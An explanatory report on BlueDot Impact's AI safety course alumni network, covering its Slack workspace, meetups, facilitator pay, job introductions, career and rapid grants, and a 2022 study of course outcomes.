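# BlueDot Impact's alumni community and networking channels

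## What is the BlueDot alumni community, and why does BlueDot maintain it?

BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit that runs free online courses on AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. AI governance pursues the same goal through law, policy and institutions, and biosecurity means preventing and containing pandemics and biological attacks. People who have taken one of the courses are BlueDot's alumni. BlueDot reported more than 10,000 alumni on its homepage in November 2026. They can contact BlueDot and one another through a "curated" workspace on the chat service Slack, an opt-in directory, and networking and question-and-answer events, all of which BlueDot listed in July 2026.

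The community serves BlueDot Impact's larger aim, stated in *About us*, to "build the workforce that protects humanity". This kind of work is called field-building, which means increasing the number, skill and coordination of the people working on a problem rather than working on it directly. *Introducing SyDFAIS*, a January 2025 essay by an outsider that uses BlueDot as its case study, takes its definition of the term from the Bridgespan Group, a consultancy that had studied more than 35 fields. By that definition, a field-builder strengthens the whole set of organisations working toward a goal rather than only growing itself. An alumni network fits this fairly well, since BlueDot has a team of 20 and almost everyone who enters the field through it has to find work elsewhere.

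### From reading groups to San Francisco

In 2021, a handful of people at the University of Cambridge wanted to work on AI safety but found no courses, no career paths and few people to talk to, so they started reading groups, according to BlueDot Impact's profile on a jobs site. BlueDot started in August 2022. It grew out of a nonprofit that helped Cambridge students pursue high-impact careers, according to *Biosecurity Specialist*, an old BlueDot job advertisement.

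Before starting BlueDot Impact, its founders had run several rounds of two courses, one on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work) and one on alternatives to animal protein. BlueDot's founding announcement said they wanted an organisation that only ran courses. The protein course is not among BlueDot's 2026 courses. The AI courses and the community around them were long called AI Safety Fundamentals, and BlueDot still used that name for its alumni page in July 2026.

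BlueDot's own timeline starts with an AI safety course for 400 participants in 2022. In 2023 BlueDot added courses in governance and biosecurity and moved to London, and from 2025 it started new rounds every month. It moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026. In the invitation to its *BlueDot Leaving Party*, BlueDot told London friends that most of its staff were leaving after three years in a shared workspace there.

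Most of the growth in staff and money is recent. In late 2025 BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio*, a post about recruiting company founders, described a five-person team that had raised $34 million since 2022. By late 2026 the team had 20 people and planned to grow to 50 within a year, and the total raised had reached $71 million. Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, lists a grant of $25.6 million over three years, recommended by its partner Open Philanthropy in 2025, which would account for about three quarters of the $34 million. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* lists an earlier grant, awarded in August 2024, at about $5 million. Good Ventures' page of the same title now lists it at about $2.5 million, after a change in February 2025, though BlueDot's timeline still shows $5 million for that year. Both grants were for general support, which BlueDot can spend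 as it sees fit, so they don't show what the alumni community costs.

### The cohort

The community grows out of course cohorts of about eight people, each with a paid facilitator who leads the discussions. According to BlueDot Impact's page for *Technical AI Safety*, one of its main courses, participants spend two to three hours reading and writing for each unit, then meet on a two-hour video call. The six units take about 30 hours in total, spread over either six weeks or six consecutive days. The other courses take between 25 and 40 hours. Most people begin with AGI Strategy, a general course on where AI is heading and what might make it go well, and specialise afterwards.

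Participants in the Technical AI Safety course spend about twelve hours talking with the same few people. BlueDot says many of them stay connected long after the course, but gives no figure. A typical graduate still leaves knowing only about eight of the other 10,000 alumni. BlueDot maintains the Slack workspace, the directory and the events to help alumni meet others outside their group.

### How many alumni there are

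An undated AI Safety Fundamentals page invited readers to join a community of more than 2,000 people who had taken its courses. Li-Lian Ang, a BlueDot staff member, used the same number when advertising a five-day course on the forum LessWrong. By 2025, BlueDot Impact was telling job applicants that it had trained about 5,000 people. Its *Head of Operations* advertisement, published shortly before the San Francisco office opened, gave the figure as over 6,000, and its jobs-site profile listed over 7,000. The November 2026 homepage gives 10,000+.

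The yearly numbers in BlueDot's timeline are roughly consistent with this. If each number covers only one year, the total for 2022 to 2024 is 4,800 people (400, 900 and 3,500), close to the 5,000 for 2025 alone. This means about half of all alumni took their course in 2025 or 2026, so they have had little time to change careers or help one another.

BlueDot uses the same total of 10,000 for "people trained", for people who have "taken" a course and for "alumni". This total is a count of people trained, not of members, so it includes anyone who took a course in 2023 and has not opened Slack since. The number of people who take an active part must be smaller, possibly much smaller.

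BlueDot's pages have also given inconsistent information. In July 2026, a summary on its website still listed over 5,000 people trained, $35 million raised and a London headquarters, although BlueDot had advertised a higher number of people trained before it moved to San Francisco. The summary was more likely out of date than based on a different way of counting, so any single total is best read as a minimum for some earlier date.

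### The argument for a network

BlueDot's reasoning starts from a shortage of people working on AI safety. In the *Startup studio* post, it estimated that about 2,000 people worked on AI safety full-time and wrote that the number should reach 100,000 by 2030, a fiftyfold increase in roughly five years. Dewi Erwan, BlueDot's co-founder and chief executive, put the current figure at two to three thousand in an October 2026 podcast on BlueDot's blog. The post states the 100,000 target as a belief, with no calculation behind it, so one can agree that the field is too small without accepting that number.

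Before redesigning its courses in 2025, BlueDot Impact interviewed more than 50 experts and concluded that the field needed treaty negotiators, chip security experts, compliance auditors, crisis responders and economists as well as researchers. This somewhat strengthens the case for a network, because treaty negotiators and chip security experts have few occasions to meet, whereas machine-learning researchers already have their own conferences.

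In its 2022 announcement, BlueDot wrote that many capable people had the interest and skills to work on the most important problems, but wanted more support before making "the career-switching leap". They did not know what work was available, or know others who were considering the same move. The founders had been in that position a year earlier. Their experience is evidence of the difficulty, but it comes from a few people at one university, and the announcement gives no data on how common the difficulty was.

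In the announcement, BlueDot said it believed such people would be more likely to make the leap if they studied the field together over a sustained period and looked at the careers open to them. The team had also been building systems to improve networking among participants, so as to create "high-value connections", and a collection of opportunities for them to pursue after the course. The contacts and openings that the alumni community offers were therefore part of BlueDot's plan from the beginning. In 2026 BlueDot still describes its work as "a talent pipeline, not just a course", and its Slack workspace as a place where job leads circulate daily.

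By BlueDot's own numbers, at least seven in ten alumni do not work full-time on AI safety, even if all three thousand people now in such jobs took a BlueDot course. The comparison is rough, because some alumni studied biosecurity and some may work on AI safety part-time. Teaching more people cannot by itself close this gap, which is why the network is so important to BlueDot's argument. BlueDot concedes in its jobs-site profile that "training alone isn't enough". If the community has a distinctive use, it is for the many alumni who know the arguments but have not, or not yet, moved into AI safety work.

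It is less clear now than it was in 2021 that contacts are what alumni lack. The founders saw no career paths at all then, but the Technical AI Safety page now names eight fellowships that alumni have entered, including MATS, a research training program. BlueDot calls these fellowships competitive. Where places are scarce, an introduction may decide who gets one without adding anyone to the field, though it could still do some good by matching people to work that suits them better. A network enlarges the workforce only if there are unfilled jobs or its members create new ones, and BlueDot's strategy since 2025 has increasingly emphasized creating jobs.

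### From courses to "talent investing"

In 2022, BlueDot planned to offer courses with a community attached. Erwan was already discussing gaps in the supply of talent that November, on the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022), but BlueDot described its business as teaching.

By January 2025 BlueDot was considering something broader. *Introducing SyDFAIS* reports that its strategy for the year might divide the organisation into four specialist teams, which would coordinate strategy for the field, train people, place them in jobs and handle public communications. The essay's author had spoken with someone at BlueDot but qualified the plan with "potentially", so it is evidence only of intention. BlueDot's recruitment that year also suggests broader aims. The job advertisement that gave the figure of 5,000 people trained also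 listed goals of placing 1,000 people in high-impact roles, raising $30 million and bringing AI safety education to millions.

Another advertisement, *Senior AI Governance Specialist*, divides the new hire's working week into strategy (20 per cent), finding talent (20), designing training (30) and placement (30). Placement means connecting graduates to opportunities, cultivating hiring managers and tracking what graduates go on to achieve. None of the week is set aside for looking after a community. In this 2025 version, graduates find work through a member of staff who knows the employers, rather than through meeting one another as in the 2022 version.

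Later in 2025 BlueDot turned to people who might start organisations. It launched the AGI Strategy course alongside a $1 million fund and attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million for past or current ventures. It invited a handful of them to in-person "incubator weeks". For the startup studio, it sought serial entrepreneurs over junior talent. Erwan has similar preferences. *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*, a MATS page for prospective fellows, lists suggested projects that include persuading maths olympiad winners or elite military units to commit to AI safety.

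BlueDot's staff list of late 2026 reflects these choices, with teams for courses, in-person programs, grants and special projects, operations, and what it calls talent investing. It has no separate team for strategy or public communications. The flagship in BlueDot Impact's *Programs* is the Deep Field Fellowship, eight full-time weeks in San Francisco with flights, housing and food paid. BlueDot has also awarded $12.6 million in grants, which let people leave their jobs or start projects. The talent investing team consists of a head and an investor for biosecurity. The team's name suggests that it picks out promising people and backs them, which would match BlueDot's description of its courses, where staff look for high-potential participants and introduce them to hiring managers.

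*About this blog* describes BlueDot Impact's current strategy post, *What we're building*, as a strategy for making sure that the most important problems in AI safety and biosecurity "have capable owners". Alongside it, BlueDot advises people to start from a problem they want to solve rather than from open jobs. An owner may have to found an organisation or invent a role, and money or a co-founder is more useful to such a person than a channel full of job leads.

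The alumni community is a small part of this scheme. BlueDot's summaries of its methods on the homepage, in *About us*, and on the blog all list courses, in-person programs and grants, but not the community. The homepage does advertise the community to applicants, promising remote and in-person events every week. Two employees, one on the courses team and one on the programs team, have job titles that combine "community" with operations. BlueDot has also begun to pay others to share the work. In 2026, BlueDot Impact's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* expanded its small, quickly decided Rapid Grants to cover events and "BlueDot community building".

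## Where do alumni meet and talk?

Alumni can meet people outside their cohort of about eight through a private Slack workspace, a directory, regular online events, and meetups in cities from Los Angeles to Kathmandu. The workspace is open only to people connected with a BlueDot course, but many of the meetups are open to anyone interested in AI safety, so alumni may meet more people there with no connection to BlueDot than fellow graduates.

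### The Slack workspace and the directory

AISafety.com includes the Slack workspace in *Communities* (2026), its list of AI safety groups. According to the entry, the workspace is for participants and facilitators in BlueDot's AI safety courses, and people can join only by invitation. The editors rate it "very active", their highest rating. They give dozens of other groups the same rating and don't explain how they choose ratings, so this is some evidence that people talk there, but not that it is busier than the open alternatives.

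Few groups on the list require an invitation. The editors rate one that does, another Slack workspace for people running AI safety field-building projects, as inactive, so restricting membership isn't enough to keep a workspace active. BlueDot's advantage is probably that its courses bring in new people every month, who can ask questions of facilitators and people who finished the same course years earlier.

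BlueDot Impact calls the workspace "curated" but doesn't explain whether staff select the members, the posts or both. In its job advertisement *Community Manager*, for a post starting in early 2024, BlueDot wanted someone to get to know the members of what was then a 1,500-person community. The manager would organise expert question-and-answer sessions and skills workshops, and send digest emails about members' successes. BlueDot also wanted someone who could analyse "community engagement metrics". It has not published these metrics, so outsiders can't tell how many alumni are in the workspace or how many of them ever post.

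The directory, on a platform called AI Safety Connect, lists only alumni who have opted in. It suits someone looking for a specific kind of person, such as a biosecurity specialist in a particular country. Slack is better for a question that many members might be able to answer. BlueDot has not said how many alumni have opted in to the directory, and if few have, most such directory searches will fail.

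BlueDot also opened a separate online space, community.bluedot.org, for people who had taken The Future of AI, a free introductory course lasting less than two hours. BlueDot Impact's *Future of AI Community Launch* was open to them and to anyone BlueDot had ever admitted to another course, even if they hadn't finished it. BlueDot's July 2026 summary of the alumni network covers Slack and the directory but not this site, so the site may have closed.

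### Online events

In 2025, the easiest way to start meeting people was BlueDot Impact's *Community Onboarding and Networking session*. The first half covered the community's resources and ways to get involved. The second half was speed networking, in which people talk one-to-one with a series of strangers for a few minutes each. The only requirement was to have completed The Future of AI, which takes two hours and involves no application or cohort.

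For *Networking for impact in AI Safety*, BlueDot Impact used people's registration answers to match them with others who had similar interests or complementary skills. It also ran speed networking with eight-minute conversations, so an hour would introduce each person to about seven others. That is nearly as many as they would meet in a cohort, though a cohort spends far longer together.

Matching seems worthwhile in a community this mixed, because with random pairs, an engineer looking for a research partner could easily spend the whole hour with people considering policy careers. Still, eight minutes is long enough to swap contact details but not much more. Any results would depend on what people did afterwards, which BlueDot has not reported.

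The AI Safety Evals Paper Reading Club meets on Zoom to discuss papers on evals, which are tests of what AI models can do and how they behave. The club accounted for four of the 13 events on BlueDot Impact's calendar in summer 2025 and five of the 20 in March 2026. Justin Dollman and Matthew Broerman were among its hosts in both periods. Because it meets often, with recurring hosts and a paper to discuss, the club is closer to a cohort than to a networking event, and people who keep coming have a chance to find out how the others think.

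Groups have since formed around other subjects. Christen Rao and Mariana Hungria hosted a governance paper reading group in late 2025, and by March 2026 they were running an AI Governance Club, apparently its successor. The March calendar also included a reading group on AI and cybersecurity. BlueDot also held one-off events with outside guests, including a session with Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and a demo day for technical AI safety.

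In 2026, BlueDot Impact's *Launching the Technical AI Safety Club* announced a Zoom room that is always open, with no agenda, preparation or schedule. The room is for alumni of the Technical AI Safety and AGI Strategy courses, current participants, and anyone else in the BlueDot community who is thinking seriously about technical work. At the launch, people introduced themselves and talked about what they were reading or stuck on, and the organisers shared a permanent link to the room.

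The room spares people in Sydney from joining calls timed for London or San Francisco, but visitors may find it empty. BlueDot tells those who do that someone will join them. If people came at random times and stayed for half an hour, the room would need 48 visits a day to have one person in it on average. Fewer visits would be enough if regulars came at the same hours, but that would in effect give the room a schedule. BlueDot has not published how many people use it.

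Some online events are national. The Canadian meetup is on the first Wednesday of every month. Participants give talks of five to ten minutes, then choose a theme to discuss in smaller groups, according to BlueDot Impact's *Canada AI Safety*. During speed networking, they meet three or four people at a time in 12-minute rounds. Two Canadian organisations, AI Governance & Safety Canada and Trajectory Labs, supported the second meetup alongside BlueDot Impact. Anyone interested in AI safety can attend, even if they haven't taken a course. Spain has had a similar online meetup. If a country's few dozen alumni live hundreds of miles apart, an online meetup is probably more useful to them than one in a single city.

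### Meetups in person

BlueDot co-hosted the first San Francisco meetup with the AI Safety Awareness Project, which runs public workshops, and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. According to BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Meetup San Francisco*, the evening lasted an hour and three quarters, with half an hour of pizza and conversation, 45 minutes of short talks and questions, and then more networking. The topics included the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and how to communicate the risks of AI. BlueDot expected its alumni to attend alongside policy professionals, start-up employees and curious San Franciscans.

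BlueDot Impact's *BlueDot Bay Area Community Picnic!*, held in late 2025, was more relaxed. People brought food to share and spent an hour in small groups, discussing their work, local opportunities and how to get into the field. BlueDot acknowledged in the invitation that AI safety "can sometimes feel intense or intimidating" and set no prerequisites. A picnic may help hesitant career changers more than a panel of experts would, since it is easier to admit uncertainty in a casual setting.

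In Los Angeles, BlueDot and the AI Safety Awareness Project worked with AE Studio, a company with its own alignment team. (Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.) The team presented its research at the first meetup, described in BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Meet-up Los Angeles*. The next meetup, held no later than July 2025, featured the company's work on AI policy. BlueDot Impact's event page lists 93 attendees, a good turnout for a city where BlueDot had only recently begun to hold events, though that number could be registrations rather than attendance. It also includes people from AI Safety Awareness Project workshops and local groups, so we can't tell from it how many alumni took part.

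The other figures are for people who had said they would go. The page for the first Singapore meetup, BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Meet-Up Singapore*, listed 67 in summer 2025. A Boston meetup that summer had 20, but it was mainly for AI safety professionals and researchers, according to BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Meet-up Boston*. The organisers put everyone on a waiting list until they could confirm a place, and asked people to propose short talks or mention that they were looking for a co-founder. Kuala Lumpur held its first meetup at about the same time, and BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Meet-Up Kuala Lumpur* invited people who were "simply curious" about AI to come and meet alumni.

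New York's meetups have mostly been about policy. At the third, BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Meet-Up NYC*, state assembly member Alex Bores took questions from the audience. The state legislature had recently passed the RAISE Act, a bill he wrote to set safety standards for the most advanced AI models. One of his aides spoke at BlueDot Impact's *State of AI Safety 2026*, alongside researchers in AI safety, economics and computing infrastructure. The organisers wanted both people already in the field and people who "don't know where to start" to attend.

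Brussels has had one of the steadier series of meetups. Tom Dugnoille hosted one at a café in summer 2025, another in late 2025 on whether the EU could shape AI safety worldwide, and a third in 2026 on Europe's supply of AI talent. The subjects suit a city where many people work on EU policy, and having the same host probably helped the series last.

London's socials took place at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), the shared workspace where BlueDot had its office. BlueDot Impact's calendar listed the holiday social there in late 2025 as near capacity. BlueDot has also promoted evenings for women at LISA. At the one described in BlueDot Impact's *WAIS*, hosts from the group Women in AI Safety London seated people at tables by interest, moved them between tables for about an hour, and left the rest of the evening free. The event was open to people who identify as women, whether they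 worked in AI safety or were only considering it. The hosts had to approve each registration, but attendees did not need to have taken a BlueDot course.

### What open and closed channels are good for

BlueDot calls all of these groups "community", but their entry requirements differ. The Slack workspace requires a connection with a course, the onboarding session required two hours of study, and the picnic required attendees to bring snacks. Host approval does not always depend on merit. The New York organisers required it for the evening with Bores, but they explained that space was limited and invited New Yorkers who were just curious.

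The main advantage of a closed channel is that its members have read much of the same material, so someone can ask in Slack about a weakness in a safety method without first explaining why anyone worries about advanced AI. Alumni may also find it easier to discuss leaving a job with people who have considered it too. But a closed channel leaves out people who could be very useful to alumni, such as experienced researchers who never needed an introductory course.

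Open meetups bring in some of those people. A graduate in Los Angeles could question AE Studio's researchers, and one in New York could question a legislator. Neither the researchers nor the legislator would necessarily have had a reason to join a workspace for BlueDot's students. Open events also let newcomers see the field before they commit to a full course. But speakers must cater for people who know almost nothing about the subject, which can bore everyone else. The Boston organisers dealt with this by inviting people according to their work rather than their course history. That is arguably the best arrangement for an alumnus who is ready to start a project, though it does little for a beginner.

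Rules of behaviour are also easier to enforce in a closed channel. BlueDot's code of conduct covers both its courses and its community. An older version, in BlueDot Impact's *Policies*, required course participants to treat one another with respect in person and online, and to assume good faith. Substantive disagreement was welcome, but BlueDot could delete needlessly rude messages and issue warnings or bans. People accepted these rules by taking part in a course, which a visitor to an open meetup may never have done. A ban is also easier to enforce in Slack, where people need an invitation to return, than at a picnic.

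### What was still running in late 2026

BlueDot Impact was still promising weekly events all over the world on its homepage in November, and the March calendar makes that believable for the spring. It listed 20 events, with 13 on Zoom, four in London, two in San Francisco and one in Brussels. "All over the world" was true mainly of the online events, since the calendar had no in-person meetups in Asia, where there had been three the previous summer.

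Joshua Landes hosted or co-hosted 14 of the 20 events on the calendar, including the biosecurity hackathon in San Francisco and the London social. Local hosts and volunteers did part of the work, but a program that depends this much on one organiser could shrink quickly if he moved to another job.

The Canadian meetup was still running in September 2026. It is unclear which reading clubs were still meeting in November and December, or whether the Technical AI Safety Club's room was still in use. London's socials are the least certain to have continued after the move to San Francisco, although in November BlueDot Impact still described London as one of its two main bases.

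## How do facilitation work, jobs and grants reach alumni?

BlueDot also pays people to lead cohorts, passes on job leads, introduces some graduates to employers and gives grants to others. Alumni have an advantage in getting most of these, though few are reserved for them. Facilitation is the oldest kind of paid work, and a course certificate now counts for less in getting it.

### Leading a cohort

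BlueDot's founders offered 342 people a place on their 2022 alignment course, enough for more than 40 cohorts of eight, and struggled to find facilitators. They sent last-minute messages asking contacts whether they were interested or could recommend someone, so it was a good time for keen graduates of earlier rounds to volunteer. BlueDot Impact later described the shortage as a significant barrier to growth.

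An older call for facilitators, AI Safety Fundamentals' *Why facilitate?*, describes a 14-week job that began with two weeks of training and ended with a sprint on participants' own projects. BlueDot paid £80 for each learning or training unit and £60 for the lighter weeks, which came to £1,180 for one group, plus £940 for each further group. It estimated the pay at £27 to £40 an hour, based on data from earlier facilitators. But it also told applicants to expect about five hours of work a week, and £80 for five hours is £16 an hour. A facilitator paid £80 would earn £40 an hour only by doing no work beyond the two-hour discussion.

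In 2024 BlueDot began giving more of the facilitation work to fewer people. Teaching Fellows each led five to ten cohorts, compared with one or two for an ordinary facilitator. According to BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment Teaching Fellow*, the role took 15 to 30 hours a week for 16 weeks and paid between £4,900 and £9,600. Teaching Fellows also helped improve the curriculum and held one-to-one calls with participants. According to BlueDot's *Teaching Fellow, AI Alignment*, candidates led a practice discussion in their interview, with the interviewers playing the participants.

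BlueDot noticed that facilitators with several cohorts taught better, gave more useful feedback on the curriculum and could better help participants after the course. Practice may well explain this, but so might the fact that good facilitators are more likely to take on extra groups.

The new role also made it easier for BlueDot to grow. In its *Case for support 2024-2026*, BlueDot expected to train about 3,000 people in 2024, up from 800 the year before, and planned to hire more Teaching Fellows to teach them. That would be 375 cohorts of eight. BlueDot would need almost 190 facilitators if each took two cohorts during the year, but fewer than 40 if each took ten. The courses could therefore grow several times larger without creating many more openings for alumni. A 2026 listing by the recruiter Jack & Jill, *Course Operations Lead at BlueDot Impact*, mentions a network of more than 40 technical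 facilitators. Even if there were twice as many across all the courses, fewer than one in a hundred alumni could be facilitators at any one time.

By April 2026 the pay was much better for the time involved. BlueDot Impact's *Facilitator* lists $250 per session for three hours of preparation and two of discussion, or $50 an hour. Each further group pays $150 per session, because the facilitator has already done most of the preparation. The AGI Strategy course has five sessions, so a facilitator earns $1,250 for one group or $2,000 for two. The pay for one group is a little less than the old £1,180 (roughly $1,500), but it is for five sessions instead of 14 weeks.

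BlueDot also expects much more of facilitators than it used to. The older call required them to know the curriculum, speak fluent English and have current or past experience in a relevant area such as machine learning or public policy. A wider understanding of AI safety and contacts in the field helped but weren't required. Now BlueDot requires knowledge that goes "well beyond our curriculum" and experience of research, governance or field-building. It looks for people who write publicly about AI safety and whose opinion others seek. It doesn't want anyone who sees the job as "low-effort passive income".

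BlueDot now also expects facilitators to notice exceptional participants and help them find opportunities after the course. It pays facilitators $250 for one-to-one mentoring, the same as for a session. Mentors on the project sprint that follows the Technical AI Safety course earn the same rate for four sessions. They must have published several AI safety projects of their own, according to BlueDot Impact's *Mentor*.

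Completing a course was never formally enough to become a facilitator, but it used to bring many people close. A policy adviser who had finished the governance course would already have met the main requirements in the older call for facilitators. By 2026, BlueDot would have ruled out the same person unless they had direct experience in AI safety or governance. Facilitation has changed from a way into the field to a job for people already in it. This choice is defensible because it probably benefits participants, who outnumber facilitators by about eight to one, but alumni have lost a useful stepping stone. In the older call, BlueDot told applicants that most facilitators learned a lot from the job and that explaining complex topics was good practice for policy work.

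Alumni who don't qualify can still practise facilitating by running independent versions of BlueDot Impact's courses. In February 2026 BlueDot explained how anyone can do this without permission, provided they use their own name and credit BlueDot for the materials. They can use its reading lists, discussion documents and facilitator training. Two academics helped revise the training in early 2023, according to *What we learned from training EA community members*. BlueDot asks these organisers to tell it about standout participants. It pays facilitators only for official local cohorts, whose leaders must have facilitated for BlueDot before or know the field deeply. Participants in these cohorts go through the usual admissions process, and if too few get in, the cohort does not run.

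People who get the job also gain contacts. In its older call, BlueDot promised to introduce facilitators to one another and match them with participants they might want as colleagues. One former Teaching Fellow became managing director of FIG, which runs research programs for early- and mid-career people. But this person had also been a diplomat and supported AI policy research, and might have reached a similar position without BlueDot.

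### Job leads and introductions

The simplest way to share a job lead with alumni is to post it in Slack. This takes BlueDot almost no effort and can reach people the staff have never met. Its weakness is that many alumni see the same post, so they may all hear of the opening sooner than they otherwise would, but none gains an advantage over the others.

Introductions are worth more, but fewer people get them. BlueDot Impact says that participants its staff pick out may meet hiring managers and people who run fellowships. In a January 2026 job advertisement, *Community & Operations Generalist*, BlueDot sought someone to point out the most promising people to colleagues, remember what alumni were working on and make "warm intros". The employee was expected to still be contacting 2026 course participants in 2028.

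BlueDot set aside about a fifth of the job for these long-term relationships. It had trained more than 6,000 people by then, so a fifth of one person's working year, split equally, would give each of them about four minutes. Other staff also help. In 2026 BlueDot advertised for a head of its AGI Strategy course who would advise promising participants on jobs, fellowships and grants, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, a jobs site for people who want to work on pressing global problems. The head of the governance course had a similar task, according to the board's summary. Even so, personal help can only go to a minority. A participant who says little in twelve hours of discussion, or who gets serious about changing careers a year later, may never be noticed.

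BlueDot Impact says on its homepage that hiring managers at "all the major AI companies and governments" recruit from its community. It doesn't name any of these managers or say how many people they have hired. Alumni do work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but they may have applied for those jobs without anyone there seeking out BlueDot graduates.

BlueDot Impact has occasionally hired alumni for small jobs. In January 2025 it advertised for "ambassadors" to promote its Intro to Transformative AI course, and only alumni of its AI safety courses could apply. The contract lasted about two weeks and paid £15 an hour, plus £100 for each person the ambassador referred who completed the course.

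A few weeks later BlueDot wanted people to review course applications at £30 an hour. According to BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Course Application Reviewer*, outsiders could apply, but former facilitators had a shorter form. The reviewers shared five to seven hours of work a week, worth at most £210 between them. That was too little to live on, but the work might provide a recent reference from an organisation in the field. It may since have disappeared, as Jack & Jill described a single employee deciding on more than 100 applications a day.

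People can attend career events without being selected. At BlueDot Impact's *Inside Pivotal*, held in late 2025, the co-directors of Pivotal Research explained what they looked for in applications to their nine-week research fellowship, which were due on 30 November. Hearing this from the people who choose the fellows is useful, but BlueDot did not restrict the Zoom event to alumni, so other applicants could get the same advice.

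### Why referrals matter

BlueDot Impact's panel *AI Safety Needs Generalists* addressed a different part of the job market, which includes program management, operations and field-building. The invitation cited two recent analyses which found that research openings attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other openings often attract only a few. Even so, people from outside the field have no clear route in. BlueDot described entry as largely informal: "Referrals and ecosystem fluency do most of the work". Ecosystem fluency presumably means knowing the field's organisations, people and ideas.

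Even employers who are short of applicants rely on referrals, probably because a generalist's ability is hard to judge from a distance. A good operations manager mostly prevents problems that no one else notices, and so has less to show an employer than a researcher with a paper. A recommendation from a trusted colleague therefore carries more weight.

An alumni network is therefore probably more useful for these jobs than for competitive research fellowships. When only two or three people apply, an introduction may fill a job that would otherwise stay empty, or bring in a much better candidate. A BlueDot graduate has also practised using the field's vocabulary, and may know a facilitator who can vouch for them.

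The same system puts people outside the network at a disadvantage. An experienced manager who has never met anyone in AI safety can't get a referral, however good they are, and employers who keep hiring this way have less reason to advertise widely. Outsiders can still get in, though. Joping Chai, one of the panellists, came to Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, from outside the AI safety community. Another, Yordanos Asmare, worked with investors, start-ups and charities for over a decade before leading people operations at FAR.AI, a research lab. The panel itself may have helped outsiders slightly, since the speakers planned to discuss open roles and BlueDot planned to put the recording on YouTube.

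Not everyone can afford the time it takes to get to know people in the field. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* describes talented professionals who spent months learning, networking and volunteering, then gave up and left for other sectors. The essay suggests the field may be unintentionally selecting people who can afford a long period of uncertainty. This is one person's account, but the worry is plausible where hiring depends on referrals, because people without savings may have to stop volunteering after a month or two, before they know enough people.

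### Grants for changing careers

BlueDot's Career Transition Grants are for people who need money and time to move into AI safety or biosecurity. According to BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*, each is worth between $20,000 and $200,000 and lets someone work full-time on the move for a fixed period. BlueDot asks recipients for weekly progress updates, holds regular check-ins and may introduce them to people who can help. Recipients who find a full-time job early return the remaining money. In early 2026 BlueDot was still designing a similar program called *The Bridge*. By late November BlueDot had awarded $5.3 million in 84 Career Transition Grants, an average of about $63,000.

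Grant applicants don't need to have taken a BlueDot course, but they do need to show concrete recent action, such as research, writing or organising. Intending to enter the field is not enough. This is a sensible way to choose people who will use the money well, but it favours those who already had some free time. BlueDot softens the rule by accepting strong work from other fields. Even if all 84 grants had gone to alumni, fewer than 1% of alumni would have received one.

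### Rapid Grants

Far more people have received Rapid Grants, which began as a way to pay for course projects. Under the rules in BlueDot Impact's *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects*, most grants were worth between £50 and £1,000. Only current participants and facilitators could apply, so alumni who weren't facilitating were ineligible. BlueDot reimbursed approved costs, such as computing power or software, but usually did not pay people for their time.

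After making 77 grants worth just over $50,000, or about $650 each, BlueDot Impact opened the program to alumni and other members of its community and raised the limit to $10,000. The new limit was in place by 22 April 2026, when Opportunities for Youth's *BlueDot Impact Rapid Grants 2026* (2026) advertised it. Staff had sometimes approached people and suggested they apply for funding for work they were already doing. This is one of the clearer benefits of being well known in the community, since a stranger doing equally good work would have had to find the program first.

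By late November 2026, the grant limit was $20,000, and grants could cover living costs and people's own time. BlueDot had awarded $4.3 million in 1,362 grants, an average of about $3,150 each, according to BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants*. In August, *Act in BlueDot's best interest* had put the total at more than $1 million. If the total was close to $1 million then, BlueDot awarded about three quarters of the money in the next three months or so, and many of those projects are unlikely to have finished by late November.

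People can now apply for any of BlueDot's grants without having taken a course, according to BlueDot Impact's *Grants*. But participants, alumni and facilitators are more likely to get a Rapid Grant, as are active members of the AI safety or biosecurity community, even if they haven't taken a course. BlueDot can't send grants to 23 countries and territories, including India and China, though alumni there can still join the online community.

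Some BlueDot grants have paid for venues, meetup series and community events in several countries. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Rapid Grants* listed "community chapters" as an eligible cost when the limit was $10,000. An alumnus in a city without a meetup can apply in about 15 minutes with a plan and a list of costs. BlueDot decides within five days on average, and successful applicants also receive introductions and invitations to events.

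This could make the events program less dependent on the few people who organise most of the events. Renting a room is cheap, though, so money is probably not the main obstacle. Someone in each city still has to find speakers, invite people and be willing to do it again the next month. BlueDot Impact's January 2026 advertisement for a community employee listed finding and encouraging such hosts among the duties.

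## Does the network help people into AI safety work?

BlueDot has published one detailed study of what its alumni went on to do, which covers a 2022 course. Almost a third of the people offered a place had moved into AI safety two years later, but BlueDot thought only about one in seventeen had done so because of the course. No one has published a study of the alumni network itself, so the evidence on Slack, events and introductions is indirect or comes from individual alumni.

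### The 2022 alignment course

Dewi Erwan and Jamie Bernardi ran the course, using a curriculum by the researcher Richard Ngo. They received 450 applications and made 342 offers. BlueDot Impact later compared how many of the 342 were working on AI safety before the course and in 2024.

For the first count, staff read the CVs, experience and career plans in the application forms and found 18 people already in the field. For the second, they searched LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blogs for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and surveyed alumni in January 2024. They found 123 people working on AI safety roughly full-time, an increase of 105. BlueDot reports the 123 as 37% of the 342, but it is closer to 36%.

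BlueDot then divided the 105 according to their plans in 2022. Eighty-five had already wanted to work in AI safety and had some idea of how to get there. BlueDot says the course helped them find good roles sooner, but doesn't say how much sooner. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plans. BlueDot compared those plans with what they had done since and with their survey answers, and concluded that most of them would not be in the field without the course.

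The 20, about 6% of the 342 students, are therefore BlueDot's estimate of the course's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. At roughly £440 per student, the course cost about £150,000, or £7,500 for each of the 20. If only 15 of them needed the course, the cost rises to £10,000 each. If the estimate is about right, either figure would be a low price for an extra full-time worker in such a small field.

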